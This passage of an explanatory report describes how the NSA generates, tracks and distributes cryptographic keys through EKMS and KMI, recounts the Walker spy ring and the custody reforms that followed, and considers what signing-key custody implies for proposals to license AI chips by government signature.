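# How the NSA Generates, Tracks and Distributes Cryptographic Keys, and What This Implies for AI Chip Governance Keys

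## What COMSEC keys are and how they differ from the keys that control a chip

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US intelligence agency best known for intercepting foreign communications, but it also protects the US government's own. This work is called communications security, or COMSEC. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets federal policy in this field, defines COMSEC in its glossary as denying outsiders the information in government traffic and ensuring that the traffic is authentic (CNSS 2015). Both aims depend on cryptographic keys, and getting those keys safely to thousands of devices in the field is perhaps the hardest part of the job. The NSA has done this with the Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) and then with its networked successor, the Key Management Infrastructure (KMI).

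Some AI policy proposals would have governments hold a different kind of key, one that controls whether an AI chip may run. How far the NSA's experience applies to such a key depends on what each kind of key does.

### Shared keys, key pairs and signatures

Barker and Barker (2025), in *Recommendation for Key Management*, define a key as a parameter that determines how an algorithm operates. Someone who knows the key can reproduce, reverse or verify the operation, and someone who does not know it cannot. They compare a key to the combination of a safe: the strongest safe gives no protection against a burglar who has the combination. The algorithm itself can be public. AES, a cipher that anyone can look up, protects classified traffic in NSA-approved equipment, and an adversary who studies its design gains little as long as the keys stay secret. (Barker and Barker wrote their draft for the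 National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, which sets standards for civilian agencies. It does not bind classified systems by default, but the underlying cryptography is the same.)

A symmetric key, the older kind, is a single secret that the sender and receiver share. The sender encrypts a message m with the key K to get c = E(K, m) and transmits c. The receiver uses the same K to recover m = D(K, c). Every participant needs a copy of the key, so a radio net of forty stations has forty copies, and a thief who steals any one of them can decrypt the messages sent with that key.

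A shared key can also authenticate messages. The sender uses K to compute a short tag from the message, and the receiver recomputes the tag and compares the two. A match shows that the message came from somebody who holds K and that nobody altered it on the way. But all forty stations hold K, so the tag cannot show which of them sent the message.

Asymmetric, or public-key, cryptography uses two related keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone, because nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. To deliver a new symmetric key, for example, a sender can encrypt it with the recipient's public key so that only the recipient can decrypt it.

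The other use is the digital signature. The signer runs the message through a hash function, which condenses it to a short fixed-length value H(m), and then applies the private key to produce the signature s = Sign(private key, H(m)). The recipient recomputes H(m) from the received message and runs Verify(public key, H(m), s), which returns valid or invalid. If anyone has changed even one character of the message, the check fails.

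The recipient also needs to know that the public key belongs to the right person. The usual solution is a certificate, in which a certification authority signs a statement that a given public key belongs to a given owner. The recipient checks the certificate with the authority's public key. The chain of certificates must end in a trust anchor, a public key that the device accepts because somebody installed it there.

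A valid signature shows that the message is intact and that someone able to use the private key signed it. It does not show that this person had permission to sign or, without a trusted timestamp, when they signed.

### The NSA's part

The NSA took over responsibility for all US government encryption systems when it was founded in 1952. According to an NSA web page archived in 2009, the agency used to make "black boxes" that secured point-to-point links, along with the paper keys to run them, and security then meant only confidentiality.

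The Department of Defense instruction *Communications Security* (2021) sets out the NSA's present duties. The NSA's director manages the COMSEC programme, acts as the central buyer of COMSEC products and sets the procedures for protecting COMSEC material. The agency also operates the printing, fabrication and electronic key management facilities that supply this material. Its current list of services includes a central facility that generates new keys, issues certificates and rekeys equipment electronically for customers around the world. An earlier edition of CNSS's rules for high-value cryptographic products required keys for national security systems to come from the NSA or an NSA-approved source.

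A unit holds keys through a registered, numbered COMSEC account. The account manager is responsible for everything the account receives, transfers, stores and destroys. A central office of record tracks what each account holds. The NSA runs one of these offices, audits the accounts under it, and maintains a National Office of Record to oversee all the other offices. The same agency therefore makes the keys, writes the handling rules and inspects many of the people who hold the keys. The Defense Department's chief information officer reviews the key management programme as a whole and chairs a COMSEC review board, but this seems to be oversight of programmes rather than of individual keys.

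Most of these keys protect messages, but the NSA apparently also generates and distributes the unlock and launch codes for nuclear weapons, according to The Week's *Generating the nuclear codes and more*. A magazine list is weak evidence for how that arrangement works, but it suggests that the agency has experience with secrets that allow whoever holds them to take an action, which is closer to what a chip key would do.

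### From generation to destruction

A key begins as random bits. If the generator is predictable, an adversary can guess the key without stealing it, which is why Barker and Barker require approved random bit generators. The key then gets a record of its owner, permitted use and limits.

Next the key has to reach the equipment. Someone can carry it there in a fill device, a portable unit that loads keys into cryptographic equipment, or a network can deliver it. The handling rules depend on whether the key is red or black. A red key is unencrypted. NIST's *RED key*, a glossary entry that takes its wording from COMSEC rules, gives a red key the same classification as the data it protects, so a red key for Top Secret traffic is itself Top Secret. A black key is encrypted with another key and can travel with much less protection. Under the same entry, an encrypted key still counts as red whenever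 the key that decrypts it is present, including when both are in the same fill device, since anyone who stole the device could then read the key.

A key has a limited life, or cryptoperiod. COMSEC keys often come in editions made up of several segments (say, one for each day of a month), and NIST calls the time an edition stays in force its *effective period*. For civilian systems, Barker and Barker suggest cryptoperiods of a day or a week for a key that encrypts large volumes of traffic on a link, and one to three years for a private signing key, as rough orders of magnitude. These limits have more to do with the chance that somebody will get the key, which grows over time, than with the strength of the cipher.

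Supersession, in the definition that NIST reproduces, is the scheduled or unscheduled replacement of COMSEC material with a different edition. Frequent replacement generally helps, but Barker and Barker warn that when people make mistakes distributing keys by hand, more frequent changes can expose keys more often. Fewer, well-controlled deliveries may then be safer.

At the end of a key's life, every copy must be destroyed, whether it is in the equipment, a backup, an archive, a fill device or a printout. The owner of a private signing key must destroy it when its cryptoperiod ends, but a decryption key may have to be kept for years because someone may still need to read old data. This conflict is one reason for the general rule that each key should serve a single purpose.

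### Disclosure and misuse

Custody of a key can fail through disclosure, when someone who should not have the key obtains it, or through misuse, when the rightful holder uses it for something nobody authorised. The official definitions focus more on disclosure. CNSS defines "compromise" mainly as the exposure of information to unauthorised people, though some versions add its modification or destruction. Misuse appears under "accountability", which requires the person entrusted with keys to answer for their "loss or misuse".

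The emphasis on disclosure makes sense for a traffic key, which is a symmetric key that encrypts messages. A cleared radio operator already reads the messages on the net, so if that operator turns traitor, the serious harm comes from disclosing the key or the messages to someone else.

Signing keys differ in that they can be misused without being disclosed. Suppose an engineer who signs firmware (a device's built-in software) after it passes its tests is pressured by a superior to sign an untested build. If the engineer complies, the key stays in its vault and no outsider learns anything, but the signature is valid, so every device that checks it will accept it.

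Much of the standard protective equipment does not stop authorised users from misusing keys. Barker and Barker recommend ten measures against key compromise, including encrypting keys, preventing people from viewing them, and keeping readable keys inside protected containers such as hardware security modules (HSMs), which use a key without releasing it. None of the ten directly restricts what an authorised user may do with a key. One is to log every access to a key in readable form, but an HSM can produce a thousand signatures without anyone seeing the key, so the log could miss the misuse entirely. To guard against misuse, a custodian would need to record each signature and what it authorised, and require more than one person to approve it. COMSEC has a version of this approval requirement called two-person integrity, the rule that no one may be alone with certain keys.

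### A stolen traffic key and a stolen signing key

Suppose a battalion's radios share a traffic key that changes every midnight, and a thief copies Tuesday's key at noon. The thief can read everything sent that afternoon, as well as any of the morning's transmissions he recorded. He can also encrypt false messages that appear to come from a friendly station. At midnight the radios switch to Wednesday's key, and the stolen key can't decrypt anything sent after that. If someone notices the theft at two o'clock, the controlling authority, which decides when each key takes effect and when it is replaced, can order the change early.

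The custodian can limit the damage from a theft in advance by choosing how long each key lasts and how many segments are stored together. A thief who copies a whole month's edition can read a month of traffic. Replacing the stolen keys does not protect messages already encrypted with them, which stay readable forever.

Suppose the thief instead copies the private key that signs firmware for the same model of radio. Tuesday's messages remain secret, at least for the moment. But the thief can write new firmware, sign it, and load it into any radio he can reach that has the matching public key, whichever battalion owns it. The firmware might make the radio transmit without encryption or stop working.

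A thief who has stolen the signing key can still use it after midnight. Generating a new signing key doesn't help the owner, because every radio still holds the old public key and accepts signatures made with the stolen one. The thief can also ignore the one-to-three-year limit on signing, and the public key often stays in service for years longer so that devices can check old signatures. The harm ends only when every radio stops accepting the old key.

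It is difficult to get devices to stop trusting a compromised key. A certification authority can publish a signed list of revoked certificates. COMSEC has a similar tool, the compromised key list, and cryptographic devices will not set up a secure connection with equipment whose key number appears on it. Both lists work only if they reach the device and the keys further up the chain are safe. Someone who steals a certification authority's private key can forge both certificates and revocation lists. If the stolen key belongs to the root authority, Barker and Barker note, everyone who relies on it has to obtain and install a new trust anchor. This usually requires expensive physical procedures, and they accept that elaborate precautions beforehand may be worth the money.

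The theft also casts doubt on messages signed before it. If the thief took the key on day 15, a recipient can still rely on a signed message they have held securely since day 1. But if a message has no trusted timestamp or reliable storage record, nobody can tell whether the owner or the thief signed it.

A compromised signing key is not always more dangerous than a compromised traffic key, because its owner can revoke it and reload the affected devices, whereas a war plan that an adversary has read can't be made secret again. What matters for custody is that the harm from a traffic key grows with the number of messages sent under it, while a signing key puts every device that accepts it at risk for as long as the device continues to accept it.

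### Why AI chips raise the question

Some proposals would make an AI chip's operation depend on a signature from a government, or from a group of governments acting together. In a simple version, the chip holds a public key, checks a signed licence against it, and runs at reduced capacity or not at all if the check fails. No government operates such a scheme today, so what follows is inference from how signatures work.

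The governing key in that design is a signing key. A thief who obtained it could license any chip that accepts it. A government that held it lawfully could refuse or withdraw licences for reasons the agreement never mentioned, without any key leaving its vault. If the custodian accidentally destroyed the only copy, nobody could issue new licences, and chips would stop as their existing ones ran out. Civilian guidance offers limited help with this use. Barker and Barker list authorisation keys, which prove a right to some privilege, as a separate type and suggest a life of no more than two years, but they add that no NIST publication specifically discusses them.

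Chips also stay in service for years, and their signature method has to stay secure for that long. Barker and Barker expect future quantum computers to break RSA and ECDSA, two widely used signature algorithms, and a move to quantum-resistant replacements is under way. If a manufacturer permanently fixed an RSA or ECDSA public key in the silicon, the chip could not switch to a replacement.

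## Paper keys and the Walker spy ring

Until the 1990s most US military keys came on paper. A key list was a printed table of settings for a cipher machine, and a key card went into the machine. The services tracked both through the COMSEC Material Control System (CMCS), which in the 1970s replaced an older system for registered publications. From the late 1960s until 1985 John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, ran a spy ring that sold copies of these keys to the Soviet Union. The keys came first from his own posts and later from those of his friend Jerry Whitworth. Both men had authorised access, and no audit caught either.

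### From the printer to the shredder

*The Communications Security Material System* (Dillon, Fox et al., 1992), a student paper by four captains at a Marine Corps school, describes the route a Navy key took. The NSA produced the key and shipped it to the Navy's COMSEC directorate, which entered it in the Navy's records and sent it to an issuing office in Norfolk or San Diego. That office then supplied the individual accounts. The NSA shipped Army keys straight to the accounts. According to the U.S. Navy's *Operations Billet Specialty*, the Navy directorate also ran the service's central office of record and monitored how accounts stored and packaged their keys.

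A Marine account held the current month's keys and three more months in reserve, plus separate keys for exercises and contingencies. This let a unit deploy at short notice, but it also left keys in a safe for months before anyone used them.

Radiomen aboard ship changed the key every day. The U.S. Navy training manual *Radioman 3 & 2* (1978) tells the radioman to put the new day's card into a spare broadcast receiver about 45 minutes before the changeover. He connects that receiver about a minute before the new day starts, so the ship doesn't miss urgent messages. Sailors later shredded the used card and signed a destruction report.

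The CMCS recorded these movements. A custodian signed for each key on arrival and reported any transfer or destruction. An auditor could then work out what should be in the safe by subtracting the items transferred or destroyed from those received. If an account had received twelve cards and destroyed five, the auditor should find seven. If he found six, somebody had lost or stolen one. This count could not detect copying, because the auditor would still find seven cards if the custodian had photographed all twelve.

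### Two radiomen

Walker joined the Navy in 1955 and rose to chief warrant officer. He served as communications officer for the Atlantic Fleet's surface force, among other posts, according to a Naval Investigative Service booklet of case summaries (put online in 2019). He also ran the Navy's message centre at Norfolk and was in charge of code security aboard submarines, according to the magazine investigation *Spy Ring* (Blum, 1986). In 1968, when a bar he owned in South Carolina was losing money, Walker drove to the Soviet embassy in Washington and asked for the security officer. He sold the officer a top-secret key list for the KL-47 cipher machine for $1,000.

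The date Walker began spying is uncertain. The Naval Investigative Service puts his visit to the Soviet embassy in late 1968, but a U.S. Naval Institute article says he supplied keys from January 1968. *Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997) dates Soviet access to Navy messages to 1967 or earlier.

In January 1968 North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, a spy ship, and with it the secrets of the KW-7, the code machine that US forces used most. According to the Naval Institute article, the services knew this but assumed that the Soviets still couldn't read the traffic without the paper key lists. They were right, so those lists became the main protection for everything sent over the KW-7.

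Walker photographed what he stole and left the film at prearranged spots in the woods around Washington. Nearly every year he also met his KGB handler in Vienna or Casablanca. He sold information about the machines as well as the keys. The Soviets gave him a device for testing the wiring of the Navy's rotors, the wheels that scramble letters inside some cipher machines.

Walker knew his access would end when he left the Navy, which he did in July 1976. In September 1974 he took Whitworth, a radioman he had once supervised, to a San Diego restaurant and offered him $2,000 to $4,000 a month for keys and messages. Walker testified that he was vague about the buyer, suggesting it was an ally such as Israel, or the Mafia. Whitworth re-enlisted, and in 1975 he was in charge of cryptographic equipment on Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean. He later handled code security on the aircraft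 carrier Enterprise and ran the message centre at Alameda, California.

The Naval Investigative Service found that Whitworth met Walker two to four times a year and each time gave him 25 to 50 rolls of film from a Minox, a miniature camera. That is 50 to 200 rolls a year. According to a press report, *Whitworth Spy Trial to Open*, the government alleged that Whitworth earned more than $332,000 and that key lists and key cards were the most sensitive material he sold.

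A jury convicted Whitworth in July 1986, and he received a 365-year sentence. His appeal failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy's Long Sentence Upheld* reported that he admitted stealing cryptographic information and denied only knowing where it went.

### How the FBI found out

Walker's wife, Barbara, knew about the spying almost from the start. She contacted the FBI in November 1984, after their divorce. According to Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an internal NSA history, the bureau at first did nothing because she was an admitted alcoholic. Agents in Norfolk took her more seriously. They obtained Walker's Navy personnel file, couldn't understand its jargon, and asked contacts in the NSA's COMSEC organisation to read it. The NSA concluded that if Walker was a spy, the country had a big problem, because he had handled so many keys.

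The FBI tapped Walker's phones and on 19 May 1985 followed him to a country road in Maryland, where he left a package of classified documents by a telephone pole. Agents arrested him at his motel early the next morning.

One other lead had come earlier in 1984, when someone signing himself "RUS" wrote to the FBI and hinted that he belonged to a spy ring. The government alleged that this was Whitworth. The FBI replied through newspaper advertisements, but RUS backed out, writing that the chance of discovery was "extremely remote, as long as I remain silent". Nothing in the accounting records pointed to him, and the case broke because of a former wife's anger.

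### Why the controls missed it

The rules at the time let one person be alone with keys, which Dillon and colleagues say is how Walker stole them. He didn't need an accomplice at work, or forged paperwork as long as he returned the originals.

Background checks did little better. *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier 2009) reprints the abstract of US Army Major Laura Heath's thesis on how Walker exploited the system that sent operational orders to ships at sea. Heath calls the personnel investigations cursory and often late. Walker had pleaded guilty to burglary as a teenager and joined the Navy as an alternative to a state institution. Whitworth was harder for any vetting system to catch, because after his recruitment he became a model sailor and received the highest ratings.

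Replacing keys regularly limits the harm from a single theft, but it doesn't help much against a thief who also receives the next key. If Navy accounts in Walker's time held reserves like those the Marines held in 1992, he could have photographed keys months before they took effect. Tamper-evident packaging might have exposed this early copying, but not the copying of a key already in use.

Heath concludes that the methods used to audit the accounts were "incapable, even in theory" of detecting illicit copying. This seems right, because an inventory counts objects, and photographing a key doesn't change the count. A destruction report can also be accurate about the paper even if photographs of it have been sent to Moscow.

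An inventory may not detect even a missing key if the records behind it are false. In July 1984 Michael Tobias, a radioman on the landing ship USS Peoria, hid key cards that he was supposed to shred. A second radioman signed the destruction report for twelve cards without watching their destruction. The records then listed the cards as destroyed, so an auditor would not have looked for them. Tobias and a friend drove to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco, found it closed, lost their nerve and telephoned the Secret Service, offering to return the cards for money and an amnesty. The FBI traced one of the calls. After his arrest Tobias asked an acquaintance to destroy nine cards hidden behind a toilet in his flat, but the acquaintance still had them when investigators interviewed him, and he handed them over. Two other cards never turned up.

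Smith, who was a Navy captain, blames the people more than the system, arguing that the NSA's handling procedures would have kept the keys safe if everyone had followed them. That may be true of the rules on background checks, and it certainly fits the Tobias case, but it is hard to apply to Walker's. A rule against copying keys works only if someone can detect the copying, and a man alone in a vault with a camera could copy them without leaving a trace in the accounting records. Smith partly concedes this at the end of his essay, where he doubts that anyone can stop an insider from copying.

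He is more persuasive on why nobody suspected the keys for so long. From the early 1970s Rich Haver, a naval intelligence analyst, saw signs that the Soviets knew things they shouldn't. Soviet collection ships kept turning up at the right place and time to watch US exercises. When the Navy investigated such incidents, it usually blamed careless talk or predictable routines. The NSA had approved the machines and written the handling rules, and Smith suspects it was reluctant to believe that either had failed. He compares this to the German navy in the Second World War, which had the same service run its ciphers and investigate possible leaks. Replacing the Navy's cryptographic systems worldwide would also have been enormously expensive, and with Walker and Whitworth still in place, the Soviets would have learned of the changes at once.

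### What the Soviets read

A month after the arrests, the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral James Watkins, said the Navy had the problem "bounded". Later in 1985, Vitaly Yurchenko, a senior KGB defector, told the FBI that Walker's material had let the KGB decipher more than a million messages. The Naval Investigative Service also puts the number at a minimum of one million.

This number is an estimate based on one man's account. Yurchenko knew about Walker only because the KGB had asked him to investigate how the Americans caught Walker, and he went back to the Soviet Union that November. Smith thinks the Soviets could have decrypted many more messages than that, but nobody outside the Soviet services knew which ones they read. Many would have been months old by the time anyone deciphered them, so Smith doubts they had much tactical value. He thinks the worst damage was probably that the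 Soviet navy learned how far behind it was and how American weapons and sensors were developing.

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger also concluded that the Soviets had made significant gains in naval warfare because of Walker, according to an article by the historian John Prados that EagleSpeak's *Spy Tale* (2010) quotes. Claims about particular operations are weaker. Smith raises the possibility that a leak doomed the US raid on the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam, where the captors had already moved the prisoners out, but he points out that the Soviets might not have risked such a good source to help an ally.

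The NSA discovered that the KW-7 and its sister machine, the KW-37, could become vulnerable to codebreaking if they carried more than a certain volume of traffic, and that the Navy routinely sent six times that volume. The Soviets may therefore have had a way to read some messages without stolen keys, though the NSA history gives no evidence that they used it.

### The reforms

Two-person integrity is the reform most clearly linked to the case. Dillon and colleagues state that the Navy introduced it for all its COMSEC accounts after the case surfaced, to prevent a recurrence. Two people had to sign for classified keys, destroy them together, and keep them either behind two locks or watched by two cleared people. The rule applied to the people who used the keys as well as to the accounts.

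Two-person integrity means a thief needs a partner or an inattentive colleague, but it does not make copying any easier to detect afterwards. In 1984 the Peoria's destruction detail already had a second man, who signed without looking. The rule also requires people and safes that ground units in the field tend to lack. By 1992 the Navy had granted waivers to tactical units, so among the Marines the rule affected only units in garrison.

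Weinberger also ordered a 10 per cent cut in the number of people with access to secrets, then about 4.3 million. Blum describes the Walker convictions only as contributing to this and other counterintelligence measures.

The third change was to replace paper keys with electronic ones that could travel encrypted, so that people had less contact with readable keys. Walker's spying helped justify this change but didn't prompt it. Before the NSA had heard of him, it learned that the KGB had set up a department to recruit foreign code clerks, with twenty officers working on North Americans alone. A study led by David Boak, the NSA's head of COMSEC, concluded that keys were highly vulnerable and that the agency should put every effort into protecting them better.

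Paper keys also caused problems that had nothing to do with spies. During the 1983 invasion of Grenada, the services could not talk securely to one another because they held different keys. In the Gulf War, Marine custodians drove many miles across open desert to sign for paper keys, and once the offensive began they couldn't keep up with the units they were supplying. Dillon and colleagues base most of their case for electronic keys on problems like these. The Navy was already sending keys by radio to its deployed battle groups. The NSA was working to make all keys, and the accounting for them, electronic by the end of the century, and it built EKMS to do this.

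## The Electronic Key Management System, from key order to destruction

EKMS could send keys encrypted, so a courier or network technician could deliver a key without being able to read it. But Walker stole keys at the posts where he worked with them, not in transit. How much EKMS would have hindered him depends on where along the route a key was decrypted and who was present.

### The four tiers

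The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017), the manual for Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard accounts, divides EKMS into four tiers. Tier 0 is the NSA's Central Facility, which has sites at Fort Meade and Finksburg, Maryland. It produces keys in large volumes, including keys that accounts can't make themselves.

Tier 1 consists of management systems that the armed services run with the NSA. Its two main sites, at Lackland Air Force Base in Texas and Fort Huachuca in Arizona, house the accounting servers and generate many of the symmetric keys for large nets. Tier 1 also includes the central offices of record and the authorities that register accounts and manage their privileges.

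Tier 2 is the COMSEC account, on a base or aboard a ship. Its manager uses two linked machines. The local management device is a commercial PC that keeps the inventory, prepares reports and stores encrypted keys. The KOK-22A key processor generates, encrypts and decrypts keys, and signs messages. A few accounts that handled only equipment had the PC without the key processor and could not receive keys electronically.

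Tier 3 consists of the users, such as a ship's radio room or an aircraft squadron. They use fill devices to load keys into radios and other end cryptographic units. The AN/CYZ-10, a fill device from the early 1990s, held up to 1,000 keys and logged what its operator did with them. The Simple Key Loader succeeded it in the 2000s. Users never receive an electronic key directly from Tier 0 or Tier 1, so a centrally made key must first pass through an account.

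### Credentials and seed keys

Before a key processor can receive keys, it needs two asymmetric keys that identify it to the rest of EKMS. It signs its EKMS messages with a message signature key, and it uses a FIREFLY key to create the credentials that other accounts use to encrypt keys for it. The account also receives a privilege certificate, which apparently records what the account is allowed to do.

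FIREFLY is an NSA public-key system. The public manuals explain what its credentials are for but leave out the mathematics. An account seems to post its credentials in a shared directory, where senders can find them.

The account manager must renew the FIREFLY key at least once a year with an electronic request, which needs no courier. If the credentials lapse, the Central Facility and the central office of record can no longer send keys to the account. The U.S. Navy tells managers to process every waiting package before they renew, probably because the key processor could not open the old packages afterwards. Annual renewal presumably gives the NSA a way to cut off an account it no longer trusts.

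Some end equipment gets its first working key in a similar way. The user loads a seed key, used only to start the process, and the device then contacts the Central Facility and receives an operational key to replace it. According to the U.S. Army's *Techniques for Communications Security* (2020), this is the most secure way to deliver a key. Its advantage is that people don't handle the key that protects the traffic.

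### One key from order to destruction

Suppose a Navy command sets up a radio net for a group of ships. It wants the Central Facility to make a Secret traffic key with a new edition each month and a new segment each day. Because the command runs the net, it is the controlling authority for the key.

The key first needs a short title, the catalogue name that identifies it in every later record. One of the Navy's examples is USKAT D 2333, edition BC, serial number 18. Only an office with a registered privilege can request a new short title and have the Central Facility generate keys under it. Each short title also has a list of offices authorised to order more. Those offices can change its distribution profile, which appears to determine who gets a copy. A false entry made in the profile before the key exists might later send a copy to the wrong account, without anyone having to break the encryption.

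The controlling authority approves the issue of the key and can do so without seeing the key itself. Asymmetric keys have no controlling authority. Instead, a command authority appoints representatives and decides which keys they may order.

The Central Facility then generates the edition. From then on the key could be stolen, because it exists in readable form inside the NSA's equipment. The Army and Navy manuals don't describe who at the NSA could extract it. The NSA assigns the edition accountability legend code 6, which means the central office of record tracks the electronic key from production to destruction.

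Code 6 provides weaker accounting than codes 1 and 2. The central office tracks every item by serial number under code 1, the strictest code for paper keys, and tracks the quantity under code 2. The definition of code 6 includes neither requirement. In the U.S. Navy's accounting software, an electronic key has an individual number only if it is designated "copy none, move once". For other electronic keys, the central office seems to know which accounts hold an edition but not how many identical copies each account has made.

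The Central Facility then encrypts the edition for each receiving account and sends it in a package called a bulk encrypted transaction. The account collects the package from a message server or over a direct connection. With the controlling authority's approval, an account manager can also forward a package by copying it to a floppy disk and emailing it from a computer on SIPRNet, the military's network for Secret information. The people who run the servers and networks can copy, delay or delete the package, but they can't read the key. Transfer reports and receipts record the key's movement between accounts.

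The services differ on how far to trust this encryption. The Navy allowed encrypted keys on the military's unclassified network if the sender encrypted them with a suitable certificate. The U.S. Army wants encrypted keys to travel only over networks approved for Secret information or above.

At the account, the key processor can decrypt the edition, and the PC stores it encrypted under a local storage key. The manager must change this key at least every 92 days and re-encrypt the whole database, which the system does not do automatically. Only the manager and the manager's alternates may use the key processor.

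To issue the key to a ship's radio room, the manager copies it to a fill device. The Army's rules for this step cover the newer KMI equipment, but the Simple Key Loader fill device was used with both systems. The key should leave the key processor encrypted under a transfer key that the fill device already holds. Each account has its own transfer keys and replaces them every quarter or every year, depending on the size of the net and how the encrypted keys travel. The Army allows unencrypted output only for a mission-critical need. The KOK-22A could also output unencrypted keys, and the Navy treated the machine as Top Secret while it was outputting an unencrypted Top Secret key.

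Someone who carries the fill device without its cryptographic ignition key, the separate token that unlocks it, can only move the key stored inside. The user is supposed to store the token apart from the fill device. A local custody document records who issued the key, who received it and when it takes effect. The account remains responsible for a key after issuing it, but if it transfers the key to another account, that account becomes responsible.

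In the radio room, an operator connects the fill device to the radio. The fill device decrypts the traffic key with the transfer key and sends it unencrypted through the fill port. The U.S. Army warns operators not to attach USB devices to the fill device during such a transfer. The operator does not need to see the key, but an operator who could connect a second fill device might be able to copy it, much as Walker copied keys by photographing them. The first device's log might expose the copying, but only if it recorded the event and somebody examined the log.

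The edition expires on the first day of the following month. The Navy sends every account a monthly list of the keys in force, but the list is only a guide, because the controlling authority may have replaced a key early after a compromise. Managers therefore have to check for newer messages before they destroy anything.

The Army gives its users 12 hours after supersession to destroy every readable copy. Encrypted copies tend to remain in email accounts and on workstations after the recipient has loaded the key, but erasing every copy of the key that encrypts them makes them useless. The account lists the edition in its end-of-month destruction report, and for a code 6 key the central office of record updates its own records.

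As with paper keys, an accurate destruction report can't rule out copying. A key recorded as "destroyed" may also still be in use. When a manager loads the key processor's own FIREFLY and signature keys from their memory devices, the Navy requires an entry recording those keys as destroyed, under the heading "filled in end equipment", even though they are then in daily use inside the processor.

### Keys made at the account

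An account with a key processor can generate its own symmetric keys, up to the highest classification it is allowed to hold, instead of getting them from the Central Facility. The Navy encourages accounts to do this. A group of ships can then replace a compromised key at sea within hours, without waiting for a delivery from Maryland or keeping months of reserve keys in a safe.

The NSA keeps some control over these local keys by distributing a file of generation rules. The key processor can't make keys for particular types of equipment without this file, and accounts must load each new version within 30 days. The rules cover how to make a key, but the NSA doesn't approve each key.

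Records of local keys are also less complete. Unless the service's COMSEC authority permits otherwise, an account may generate only code 7 keys, which the account tracks but the central office of record does not. The command that generates a key normally becomes its controlling authority, so one command can decide that a key is needed, make it, choose who receives it and keep the only record. Keys from some other approved generators don't get an accountability code.

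Local generation probably reduces the damage from a theft at the central office but makes misuse at individual accounts harder to detect, so it is hard to say whether the system as a whole becomes more or less secure. A thief at one account can compromise only the keys that pass through it, and a local key might protect just a single net for a few days. But every account becomes a place where new keys exist in readable form, and the central office would have little chance of noticing if a manager generated an unneeded key or gave a copy to an outsider.

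### Over-the-air rekeying

Over-the-air rekeying replaces a radio net's traffic key by radio. The U.S. Navy recommends it for carrier strike groups and amphibious groups. Each ship first loads a shared key-encryption key, K, which protects other keys rather than messages. The control station then generates a new traffic key, T, and transmits E(K, T), which is T encrypted under K. Each ship's equipment uses K to recover T.

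Under the Army's procedure, the control station first tells the other stations when it will send the key and which circuit the key is for. In manual rekeying, the operators prepare their equipment, receive the key and switch to it when the control station tells them to. In automatic rekeying, the receiving operator does nothing. Either way, nobody on the receiving ships has to handle a readable traffic key.

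*Electronic Updating*, a page from an Army radio manual, allows only traffic keys to travel this way. Soldiers had to deliver key-encryption keys physically. The restriction makes sense because a thief who had both K and the current traffic key could decrypt each day's new traffic key as it arrived, until the net also replaced K.

The Army later found a way to replace the transfer keys in fill devices without some of these trips. A remote unit with two loaders whose transfer keys expire on different dates can receive a replacement key over the air instead of taking a loader back to the account.

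Keys sent by over-the-air rekeying require less record-keeping than keys on paper. The Navy requires stations that generate, send or relay a key to log it, but exempts those that only receive one. Account managers don't have to witness the transmission, although they are supposed to review the logs from time to time. So if the control station's log is wrong, the receiving ships may have no records of their own to correct it with.

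A related method, over-the-air transfer, sends a key over a secure link without changing the key that protects the link. The receiving operator can extract the new key into a fill device and load it into other equipment. This is useful for a ship that needs keys for several circuits, but it means a person again holds a portable copy of the key.

### Benign fill and the remaining points of exposure

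There are several ways to get a readable key outside the usual path from the Central Facility to the radio. In 2017 some Navy keys still existed in both physical and electronic versions, and a photograph of the physical version would still have revealed the key. An account could also import a physical key into its computer and send it on electronically. The Navy considered this reproducing the key and required the controlling authority's approval before an account could send the key to another account.

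Account backups present a different risk. When a key processor fails, the manager uses reinitialisation keys to recover the PC's protected data with a new processor. Navy accounts made four copies of one such key and two of another. The Navy classified these keys at the level of the most sensitive material in the account but did not require two-person integrity for them. It may have left out that requirement because the reinitialisation keys can't output a key by themselves. A thief would presumably also need the database and a working key processor.

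Benign fill addresses the exposure at the fill port. The U.S. Navy defines "benign" as a condition in which human access to cryptographic data cannot compromise it. The sender encrypts the key for the end cryptographic unit itself, such as a radio. The account manager, courier and radio operator can all handle the encrypted key, but only the radio can decrypt it, and nobody can extract the decrypted key. The U.S. Army requires no further accounting for a key once such a device has decrypted it, but a key decrypted anywhere else goes back under full control.

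If every device had worked this way, Walker could not have copied keys at his post, though he could still have copied the messages. But benign fill requires equipment that can decrypt its own keys, and much of the equipment in service could not do this. The Army was still describing readable transfers through the fill port in 2020. Even with benign fill, keys would still be readable where they are generated, and the people who order and issue them could still misuse them, since a manager can load a valid key into the wrong radio without reading it.

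### What remains of EKMS in 2026

The move from EKMS to KMI began with the accounts. The Army started replacing its EKMS workstations with KMI equipment in fiscal year 2012, and its 2020 manual describes an account built around a KMI client and a new key processor.

The upper tiers have lasted longer. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reviews major defence programmes before full deployment. DOT&E's *Key Management Infrastructure (KMI)*, written after the NSA revised the programme's schedule in September 2023, lists the delivery of EKMS Tier 0 and Tier 1 products as work KMI still had to take over. The NSA was then aiming for a full deployment decision in fiscal year 2027. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, still covers KMI.

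Official websites also suggest that EKMS is still running. In July 2026 the NSA's website still described the Central Facility as the centre of EKMS. Naval Information Forces' web page *Naval Communications Security Material System (NCMS)*, online in April 2026, says that the Navy's central office of record serves both EKMS and KMI accounts. Both pages are undated and may be years old, so they are weak evidence that any particular EKMS account is still active. Together with the test office's schedule, though, they make it likely that Tier 0 and at least part of Tier 1 still supply keys, mostly to accounts that have moved to KMI.

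## The custody rules at a Navy COMSEC account

Electronic delivery reduced the number of people who could read a key, but someone at each account still has to store, issue and destroy keys. The U.S. Navy's June 2017 manual, EKMS-1E, sets out how to do this.

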